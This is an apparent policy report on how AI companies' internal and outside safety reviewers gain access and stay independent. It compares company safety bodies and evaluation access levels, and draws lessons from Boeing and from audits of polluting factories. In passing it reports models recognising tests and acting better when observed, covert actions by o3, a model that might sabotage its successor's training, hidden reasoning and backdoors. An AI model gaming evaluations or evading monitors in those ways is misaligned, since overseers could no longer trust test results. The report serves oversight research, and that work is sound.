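Raji and colleagues describe the audit's documents in much more detail than the auditors' power. The audit can inform a decision to abandon a product whose risks outweigh its benefits, but management makes that decision. The procedure also does not specify whom the audit team reports to, so a company could run all five stages with auditors who work for the head of product. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit.

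Auditing the early stages is still an improvement on testing a finished model. During scoping, an auditor could ask why the lender wants to score applicants with irregular incomes at all if it has hardly any data on them. Bank guidance also covers a model's purpose and data, but it focuses mainly on the risk to the bank.

### Safety bodies at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The leading AI companies have second-line bodies, and OpenAI also has a committee of directors above that body. The entries for Anthropic and Google DeepMind in this table follow the safety policies they published in 2025.

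| Body | Members | Answers to | Power over a release | Main document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Staff from several parts of the company | Company leadership | Recommends | Reports on capabilities and safeguards |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Part-time directors | Board of OpenAI's nonprofit | Can delay or halt it | None public |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | One executive | Company leadership, with decisions going to the board | Decides with the chief executive | Reports on capabilities and safeguards |
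| Google DeepMind's safety councils | Executives and senior staff | Company leadership | Judge whether the safety case is adequate | Safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptable |

OpenAI has the clearest split between advice and authority. According to its *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, written before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, the Safety Advisory Group evaluates risks and safeguards and makes recommendations to leadership. The Safety and Security Committee oversees major releases and can delay one until it is satisfied. Since the company restructured in October 2025, the committee has belonged to the board of the nonprofit that oversees the business. Its members may consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety, not shareholders' financial interests.

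The committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". Its requests for more data before a final review also caused delays. Kolter said the company had not pushed back. The 2011 bank guidance called for this kind of evidence, and few internal review bodies can offer it publicly. But Kolter was describing his own committee, and the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long or over what concern.

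Not For Private Gain questions how much the committee can see. There is no public evidence that it has its own staff, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company told it about the earlier containment failures that led to the Hugging Face breach. Everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sits on the company's board. Two directors who joined both boards run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

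The advisory group's position has also become less certain. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy, makes the group responsible for determining whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. A second framework, published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules, does not give the group those responsibilities. Not For Private Gain regards this as a retreat. OpenAI had not repealed the first framework, so the change mainly affects what a regulator could enforce.

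Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, two people, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive, decided whether a model could go ahead, after seeking feedback from inside and outside the company. They had to send their decision and the supporting reports to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares and can elect most of the directors. The officer that year was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also chief science officer. Someone with that job hardly seems independent of the developers, though he had the standing to stop them.

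Anthropic provided a better example of internal review in October 2025, when it published a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. At the same time, it released a separate critique by its Alignment Stress-Testing team. Readers could see where one group of employees doubted another, which is rare.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework allowed general release of a model that had reached a danger threshold only after an appropriate governance body had judged its safety case adequate. The bodies it named included the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council. This was a real check, but company executives controlled it, and outsiders have no equivalent of Kolter's testimony to show whether it has ever blocked a release.

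None of these bodies is a third line. Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, argued in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) that AI companies should add one. He proposed a team independent of senior management that reports directly to the board. It could find risk practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and act as a contact point for whistleblowers.

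The Hugging Face breach strengthens his case. OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitors of models' written reasoning did not run on the evaluations involved. An auditor could have discovered this by comparing the company's policy with its logs, but part-time directors are unlikely to discover it by themselves. However, auditors with a background in finance may not understand the systems, and a team that checks procedures can confirm that a test took place on schedule without noticing that the test is useless. The team's members would also still be employees with shares. Even so, the proposal would supply much of what OpenAI's committee appears to lack, at a small cost for a company of that size.

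### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

Boeing's internal reviewers had government authority, which AI companies' reviewers do not have. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows aircraft makers' employees to certify parts of a design on its behalf. On the 737 MAX, these employees represented the FAA, but Boeing paid them and its managers supervised them. The aircraft's new flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

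The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives traced part of the failure to this arrangement in its final report (2020). In 2013, Boeing staff worried that describing MCAS as a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training, so they planned to present it outside the company as part of an existing system. A Boeing employee acting for the FAA agreed to the plan. In 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether the software was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, but the aircraft entered service with that flaw. When Boeing surveyed the employees who acted for the FAA in 2016, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it.

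Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that gave the FAA more control over who holds these positions and prohibited interference with the holders' work. An expert panel set up under the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit and reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that some remained, particularly in decisions about salary and about whom to furlough first.

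The two crashes had many causes, so they cannot show how much the reporting arrangement contributed. But legal authority and technical skill were not enough when the company controlled the reviewers' careers. Reviewers at AI companies have less protection, because they represent only their employer.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

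OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that the three safety researchers it fired "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company later described a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals "were about safety concerns or speaking out". NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said each of the three had violated its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also quotes an internal memo in which a research leader stated, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company did not publish the specific violations.

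Korbak, one of the researchers, said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Balesni, another of the researchers, said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever having shared its intellectual property.

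Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say she had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it failed to do so. They say that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. They addressed the letter to the Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee, among others. They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

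According to Constantin, it was reported later in October that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research. In a letter dated 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked the company what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. Disappearing messages are consistent with a leak, but also with ordinary caution, and the researchers have an interest in their own version being believed. A company that holds dangerous technology must also be able to dismiss safety staff who mishandle secrets, since they often have unusually wide access. But OpenAI could have given the three researchers its reasons in writing without making them public. Korbak says he received no written reasons. If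 he is right, the researchers' former colleagues cannot tell which conversations are safe to have, and cautious employees will have fewer of them, whether or not the dismissals were justified.

### What an internal reviewer needs at minimum

Reviewers should not report to anyone who gains from the launch. They need a manager outside the development team and the right to take a finding to the board without asking that manager first. The two OpenAI employees got their warning to executives, but those executives also wanted the models to ship on time. Directors need some staff of their own to check such warnings. Otherwise, they will have to ask the same executives whether the warnings are correct.

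An internal reviewer also needs some authority over the release. The strongest form is the power to stop it, which risk-control staff had under the 2011 bank guidance. A company unwilling to grant that power could let a named executive overrule the reviewer, as long as the executive gives written reasons and the board receives them before the release. A mistaken objection then does little harm, and if the objection proves correct, nobody can later claim that the company didn't know about the problem.

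People outside the development team should decide a reviewer's salary, bonus and promotion, based on the quality of her reviews. Boeing's experience suggests that the same should apply to the order of layoffs. Shares are harder to deal with. A company could pay reviewers more in cash and less in shares, or make them wait years before they can sell, so that a short delay to a release matters less to them. Neither would remove the bias that comes from working for the company.

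Protection from retaliation has to cover dismissals for other stated reasons, because an employer that wants to punish a reviewer will rarely say so. As a reasonable minimum, a reviewer facing dismissal should get written grounds, a chance to reply, and a decision by someone whose work she has not criticised, such as a board committee. The company should also write down what she may tell outsiders. This has become more pressing at OpenAI, which announced in November 2026 that it would have embedded assessors, including Apollo Research. Staff who approach Apollo without pre-approval cannot discuss anything substantive until Apollo has involved the company, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

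MEASURE 1.3 requires none of these four conditions, and even if a company met them all, its reviewer would still lack the freedom to publish, which is one of the five kinds of independence. The conditions are also unrealistic for a company of twelve people, where everyone reports to the founder and owns shares. Such a company would probably do better to pay an outside assessor for a few weeks than to appoint one of the twelve as its internal reviewer.

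## How much must outside assessors be able to see?

An outside assessor with no shares in a company and no manager there may still have to take the company's word for most of the facts. Suppose a lender lets an outside laboratory send invented applications to its loan model and read the scores. The laboratory can then report how the model treats those applications, but only the lender can show it what data the model was trained on, whether real applicants are scored by the same version, and how often staff overrule a score. Even if the laboratory is honest, its verdict on anything it could not check is worth little.

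*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) accounts for limited access in a rating scheme with four overall grades. The lowest grade means the assessor had too little access to judge the system. The second-lowest means the assessor had enough access and found the system below basic industry expectations. If lack of access prevents the assessor from rating even one item, the whole system gets the lowest grade. The scheme is crude, since refusing one document counts the same as refusing everything, but it gives a company a lower grade for hiding a bad component than for showing it.

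### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths of access to a model. With black-box access, an assessor sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs, much as a customer does, but cannot see how the model computes them. The company can make this access more informative by switching off the filters that block dangerous requests, or by supplying a "helpful-only" version that it has not trained to refuse. It can also show the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. These additions help an assessor tell whether a model can't do something or is only refusing to.

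Black-box tests are bad at finding rare failures. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each conversation, the chance that n independent test conversations all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. With n = 10,000, that chance is 5% when p is about 0.0003. So 10,000 test conversations without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000. A model that holds a million conversations a day could still fail about 300 times a day. Even this conclusion assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones.

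Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each token (a word or part of a word). Suppose a dangerous answer consists of four tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 in turn. The probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.001. An assessor who can only read outputs needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that answer once. With log-probabilities, the assessor can calculate this probability, but has to know which answer to look for. Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning (training the model further on the assessor's own data), which may bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed.

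White-box access lets an assessor see and change a model's internal workings. These include its activations (the numbers the model computes while producing an answer) and its gradients (which show how small changes inside the model would affect the result). An assessor might find signs in the activations that the model is lying, or alter them to see whether its behaviour changes. The assessor can run these tests through an interface on the company's own servers, so the company doesn't have to hand over a copy of the model.

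### Documents, staff and training records

Even with complete access to a model, an assessor learns little about how the company built it or uses it. To learn that, the assessor needs documents, such as internal test results and incident reports, and conversations with the people who wrote them. One kind of access doesn't replace another. For example, Charnock and colleagues note that a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, is very hard to find with black-box tests even if the assessor has the full training data.

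AEF-1, a voluntary minimum standard for outside evaluations, sets conditions for access to the AI system, data and documentation. But according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), it does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who created the system.

Training records are the most sensitive material. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outsiders test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and inspect the training data and the signals that rewarded the model for some answers over others. The outsiders would also review a log of the developer's decisions, including what staff noticed during training and how they responded.

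The log matters because a series of sensible fixes can hide a problem. Suppose a developer notices alarming statements in a model's reasoning, trains the model on examples of nicer reasoning, and does this ten times. The training may have fixed the problem, or it may have taught the model to leave signs of it out of its written reasoning. An assessor who sees only the finished model cannot tell how many rounds of correction it went through. Apollo, which specialises in testing models for deception, intends to carry out such assessments and would benefit if they became standard, but the argument about the log is sound.

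### Three access levels for testing a model

In their January 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues defined three levels, each combining model access, information and time, for tests of dangerous capabilities such as helping with cyberattacks.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | What the assessor can conclude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought and filters that the assessor can switch off | Outline of the training data, the model's standing instructions, statements about internal tests, description of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Whether the model has obvious vulnerabilities |
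| AL2 | Adds log-probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, and fine-tuning | Adds the methods behind internal tests and the settings of the model's tools | At least 20 business days | How capable the model is, with more reliable estimates, and how well its safeguards resist targeted attacks |
| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients and fine-tuning towards any objective the assessor chooses | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and the thresholds of safety filters | More than 20 business days | Probably the most accurate estimate of risk, and whether internal records support the company's reported results |

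The paper suggests AL1 for a minor update or a low-risk model, and AL2 for a large jump in capability. AL3 might suit a model whose release depends on the test results.

In January 2026, AL1 roughly matched what the paper described as best practice, except that assessors often got much less time. The paper called AL2 "clearly within reach" because it was unlikely to pose significant security risks, and existing technical and legal safeguards could probably handle those that remained. Companies had also provided several parts of AL2 on separate occasions. For AL3, no outside assessor had tried white-box methods on a closed model, which its developer keeps on its own servers. The paper relied on public information, so companies may have allowed more access in private.

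### Four assurance levels for auditing a company

An access level describes what an assessor may examine, while an assurance level describes how much confidence the resulting verdict deserves. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and dozens of co-authors proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026. Brundage had co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* defines such an audit as checking a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluating its systems and practices, "based on deep, secure access to non-public information", a definition that excludes most black-box testing.

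*Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* summarises the levels. An AAL-1 audit takes a few weeks and uses limited non-public information. AAL-2 takes months and adds internal information, including staff interviews. AAL-3 takes years and covers nearly all internal information. AAL-4 also lasts years, but it is continuous, gives auditors access to everything, and aims to detect deception.

*Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports that AAL-1 was feasible at once because it resembled the outside tests that AI companies already paid for. The proposal urged leading developers to get AAL-1 audits immediately and AAL-2 audits within a year. An AAL-2 audit should expose negligence, cherry-picked results and gaps between a company's policies and its conduct. The two higher levels were goals for later, if only because they take years.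 Apollo's pilot at OpenAI involved six people and lasted four months, about as long as an AAL-2 audit, though *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes the access as "scoped".

The two scales measure different things, so a high level on one doesn't guarantee a high level on the other. An assessor with AL3 access to a model could examine every activation and still know little about whether the company reads its incident reports.

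### One safety claim at each assurance level

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence to continue safely: training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to subvert them, the model never attempted to do so during internal use, and the developer would detect any reasoning about doing so.

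For the third claim, suppose the company has used the model for 10 million internal tasks. The assurance levels do not prescribe particular checks, but an assessor could use the access at each level roughly as follows.

At AAL-1, the assessor tests the model for a few weeks and reads the company's summary of its monitoring. If neither shows any attempted subversion, the assessor can report that the model attempted none in the tests, but can only repeat the company's claim that it attempted none in internal use.

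At AAL-2, the assessor can ask staff which tasks the monitors covered and who dealt with the alerts. The assessor might learn that the monitors covered 8 million of the 10 million tasks, and that a busy team closed some alerts without reading them. The claim would then need to change from "never" to "not in the 80% of tasks that the company monitored, as far as anyone checked".

An AAL-3 assessor can search the raw logs, including those of the 2 million unmonitored tasks, and plant fake attempts at subversion to see how many the monitors catch. If the monitors catch 90 out of 100, they would probably have caught most real attempts of the same kind. This is much stronger evidence, but it still depends on the company keeping complete logs and handing them over.

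At AAL-4, the assessor no longer assumes that. With continuous access to everything, the assessor can compare the logs with separate records of computer use and look for missing periods. A clean result would then also be good reason to believe that nobody had hidden the evidence. Kahn reports that this level is meant to be "treaty grade", or strong enough to support international agreements. Even so, it could not prove that something never happened, because a model might subvert its developers in a way that nobody recognises.

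### Why testing only the finished model may be too late

Until recently, outside assessors often tested only the finished model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) sets out three objections to this practice.

Companies use their models internally, often long before release, and some of the worst outcomes could happen during that period. For example, a model with goals its developers did not intend might try to tamper with the training of its successor. The Hugging Face breach happened during internal testing, so a test just before release would have come too late to prevent it.

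Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. For example, no test of a finished model could have revealed that OpenAI's reasoning monitors were not running on the evaluations that led to the breach.

The third objection is that models can recognise a test and behave better because of it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and measured how often it then took covert actions. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed the model's thoughts about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such thoughts. Editing a model's reasoning might disturb its behaviour in other ways, but the rate moved in the expected direction both times. An assessor with ordinary black-box access could not have run this experiment, and so would have seen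 the 13.2% rate but not the 24.2%.

Assessors who read only the chain of thought can miss test recognition, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model, it found signs of unstated test recognition 6.5% of the time. The model stated its suspicion only 0.8% of the time. Apollo therefore wants companies to give outside assessors access to activations by default when there is reason to suspect test recognition. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out that a company may release a model with too few safeguards if nobody notices that the model is behaving well only for the test.

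The value of training records is less certain. According to Apollo Research, a good final test could catch a model that secretly works against its developers, unless the model chooses its moments well and nobody can properly understand its reasoning. Checkpoints from earlier in training help only if the problem was visible then and later became hidden. Apollo considers this likely but is very uncertain.

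The final test is still useful, since it examines something close to what customers will get. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, describes a more sophisticated approach that spreads tests across a model's life. Assessors would test a model when it exceeds the previous best on general benchmarks, after major changes such as adding web search, and when outside research makes existing models more capable.

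### Time limits and other practical obstacles

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as enough for most model evaluations. In 2025, outside assessors of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In one to three weeks, assessors can run existing tests and try some obvious attacks. According to Charnock and colleagues, they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones to an unfamiliar model or repeat a test that went wrong.

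If testing starts when the model is finished, every extra day given to assessors delays the launch. If it starts earlier, the developers may keep changing the model, and the assessor will have tested a version that nobody will use. Assessing the training run while it is under way avoids much of the delay. Deeper access can also make up for some lost time, because log-probabilities give precise results from fewer attempts, but many documents don't help an assessor who has only four days to read them.

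Companies must also find staff to supervise visitors and answer questions. Assessors are even shorter of staff. The work requires both technical and governance skills, and Kahn notes that people with both often receive lucrative offers from the companies they would audit. An assessor who spends months inside one company also has less time to test other companies' models.

### Why companies limit access, and what could change their minds

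Security is the companies' best argument for limiting assessors' access. A thief who stole the login of an assessor with deep remote access might be able to copy the model or remove its safeguards. A dishonest assessor could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Even log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design.

Companies also worry about trade secrets, especially when the same assessor works for their competitors. Apollo Research distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk from those that fit into a few sentences. A company can protect bulk secrets, such as training data, by keeping them on its own machines and limiting how much anyone can copy out. Technical controls can't take back a short secret, such as a clever training method, once an assessor has understood it, so the company must rely on a confidentiality agreement.

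Assessors often need logs of how customers use a model to check whether the monitors work. These logs can contain medical questions, unpublished contracts or anything else customers typed, and those customers never agreed to an outside review. Research centres that hold health records screen any material before it leaves the building, and AI companies could do the same.

A company that invites a deep assessment also takes a legal risk, because the assessment may produce evidence against it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While deep assessments remain voluntary, a rival can avoid this risk by refusing one.

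Their main remedy is to bring the assessor into the company's offices. The assessor uses a company laptop, works in a secure room if necessary, and takes out only material that the company has screened. The European Central Bank already inspects banks in a similar way, with lockable offices and read-only access to systems. On-site assessors may still overhear secrets unrelated to their work. But employees know these secrets too, and many can join a competitor immediately, so an assessor whose contract forbids joining one for a year may be a smaller risk.

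On-site review therefore greatly weakens the security objection. It also lets assessors study internal systems as they are. A copy built for remote testing can quickly go out of date, and the assessor may be unable to tell whether it was ever accurate.

For remote work, *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes protected hardware that would let assessors analyse a model's internal signals without seeing its raw parameters, and would limit what they could take out. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, note that assessors also need to keep their test questions private, because a developer who saw them could train a model to pass. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot of "double-blind" evaluations in cryptographically secure environments. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, present the pilot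 as a way to build trust in tests of proprietary models. Such tools will probably need to become faster and easier to use before they can handle deep tests of the largest models.

A simple way to settle disputes over access is parity, which means giving outside assessors the same access the company's own testers used. Apollo Research would allow exceptions only if the company showed that the access was unnecessary or that an alternative worked as well. But under this rule, a company that barely tests its own model would have to give outsiders very little access.

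### Access without methods or stated claims

The main reply to all these proposals is that access is not evidence, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) puts it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. No settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught their models only to do well on those tests. Companies also don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute.

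An assessor could spend a year inside a company under these conditions and come away with little more than an impression. Batalis (2026) suggests in *What Did We Actually Measure?* asking what each safety test measured and which claims the result supports. If a company says only that it takes safety seriously, an assessor can't usefully answer the second question.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that embedded assessments may achieve little if the assessors lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. It proposes that developers state their safety claims and that assessors try to verify or falsify them. Assessors would then know what to test, but a developer could leave out the claims it expects to fail. A standard list of claims, such as Apollo's four, would make omissions easy to spot.

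The lack of methods is harder to fix, because assessors can't develop ways of studying training records they have never seen, and companies hesitate to show those records to people without a proven method. Apollo Research suggests starting with an old training run, whose secrets have lost much of their value. Alternatively, the company could share only the data from between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. The assessor would then have a known change in behaviour to explain and a small amount of data to search, and the company would risk little if the method failed.

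## What keeps an outside assessor free of the company it assesses?

Deep access makes an outside assessor more useful but also ties them more closely to the company. An assessor who has worked in its offices for four months relies on its staff for explanations, knows some of them well and may hope to come back for the next model. A company can influence an assessor in at least six ways, and each has a usual safeguard.

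| Influence | Why it might soften a report | Usual safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection | The company can pick an assessor with a record of lenient reports | Someone else assigns the assessor |
| Payment | A client who dislikes a report can withhold the fee | A fixed fee, from money the company does not control |
| Shares | A bad finding lowers the value of the assessor's holdings | No holdings, or no part in that assessment |
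| Future work | The company can refuse the next contract, or access to the next model | Terms of several years, or access that the company cannot withdraw |
| Jobs | The assessor used to work there, or would like to | A waiting period between the two jobs |
| Friends and family | A harsh finding hurts people the assessor cares about | Disclosure, or no part in that assessment |

Selection and payment have the best evidence, because a group of economists changed both for real auditors and measured what happened.

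### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit, and most of them hire and pay a private auditor. The rules included respectable safeguards: audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, an auditor could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were presumably not taking all the readings.

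Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years with the state's pollution regulator. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit these private audits. They picked 233 at random and changed four things for them:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
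2. The auditor's fee came from a central pool. It was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

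The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some of these plants so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

Under the old system, auditors hired by the plants reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but back-checks found 59% over it. The auditors put 73% of plants just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, while the back-checks found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new arrangement cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

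In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants it had been assigned than at plants that had hired it. This suggests that the new arrangement had not simply attracted more honest firms.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly in water and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that the regulator rarely closed a plant or cut off its electricity unless pollution was far above the limit, so only the worst polluters had much to fear from an honest report. The average also depends partly on a few extreme readings at plants under the old system, and when the researchers capped these, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14. They put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per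 plant and the benefit, very tentatively, at $7,300.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes produced the results, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution rose sharply when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this pay helped, but the comparison was not randomised. The researchers argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings. With back-checks alone, auditors known for leniency would still win business. Two years is also too short to learn whether the back-checkers would eventually collude with the auditors.

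### What carries over from factories to AI

The central pool is the easiest part to apply to AI, because it doesn't depend on measuring chimney emissions. AI companies could pay into a fund that hires assessors at a fee set in advance.

Random assignment is much harder when few assessors are qualified. In Gujarat, 18 firms audited assigned plants in the first year and 27 in the second, so an auditor would probably not see the same plant again soon. If only three organisations can judge whether a model might escape human control, each has a one in three chance of being assigned the same company the next year, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with that company. Assessors also have different expertise. SecureBio, for example, specialises in biological risks, so a lottery that sent it to examine a company's monitoring of AI agents would waste its time and the company's.

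Taking the choice of assessor away from the company probably matters most, whether or not assessors are assigned at random. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors who need time to learn a client's books should stay for longer than a year. AI assessors also need time to learn how a company trains and monitors its models. A body outside the company could appoint a suitable assessor for, say, three years, and the company would have no right to end the term early.

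Back-checks need something that two people can measure in the same way. A second assessor can rerun a set of test prompts, but *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that the same input can produce different outputs by chance, and that a system that passed last month may behave differently today. The second assessor therefore needs the same version of the model and must allow for chance. If a model fails 5% of the time, the failure rates measured in two runs of 1,000 prompts, both done honestly, will often differ by a percentage point and occasionally by two. Judgements are harder to check, because if two assessors disagree about whether a company's risk report supports its conclusion, no measurement can settle it.

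Back-checks alone also work only if the penalty is large. Suppose an honest report would cost an assessor a $2 million contract, and a checker examines one report in five and catches any dishonesty in the reports it examines. The assessor still gains from dishonesty, on average, unless getting caught costs more than $10 million. Taking away the company's power over the contract is easier than raising the penalty that high.

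A report's effect also depends on who reads it. Gujarat's worst polluters cleaned up because a regulator could cut off their electricity. A company that volunteers for an assessment usually faces no comparable threat, so a more honest report might change less than it did in Gujarat.

Gujarat's auditors made up numbers, and there is no good evidence that AI assessors do that. The more likely problem is the unconscious bias that Moore and colleagues found among accountants. Gujarat shows how badly a system can fail when companies choose and pay their own assessors, but it isn't evidence of how badly AI assessments are failing now.

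### Credit ratings, Enron and the PCAOB

A well-known assessor with a reputation to protect is not necessarily safer than an obscure audit firm, as credit rating agencies showed before the financial crisis of 2008. Three large agencies dominated the market, and companies that issued bonds paid the agencies to rate them. The US commission that investigated the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

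Poor models and falling house prices explain some of this, but Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that point to commercial pressure. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that one agency's surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team closer to the business, and that the gap between the two teams predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by an agency paid by issuers and an agency paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. In 2008, New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to charge upfront, which made it harder for an issuer to withhold the fee for a rating it disliked, but the issuer still chose the agency.

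Enron, a US energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. In 2000, its financial auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from the audit and about $27 million from other work for Enron, so disputing the accounts would have put both sources of income at risk.

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises this nonprofit, which decides which firms may audit public companies, inspects samples of their work, investigates misconduct and imposes fines. Public companies and brokers pay a compulsory fee to fund it. The Act also stopped auditors from selling several kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and required the partner in charge of an audit to step down from that role after five years. A firm can't audit a company if the company's chief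 executive or chief financial officer worked for the firm on the company's audit in the previous year.

But companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former SEC chairmen had supported making companies change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not require it. The United States therefore got something like Gujarat's back-checks without its random assignment or central pool. In 2024, PCAOB inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinion in 39% of the audits inspected, down from 46% the year before. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the typical audit is probably better. Still, these are bad figures for a profession with detailed standards and two decades of inspection.

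Several people have proposed an AI equivalent. In 2022, Raji and others recommended an oversight board for AI auditors, drawing on finance and other fields. Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, promotes a system in which governments license private assessors and can take the licence away.

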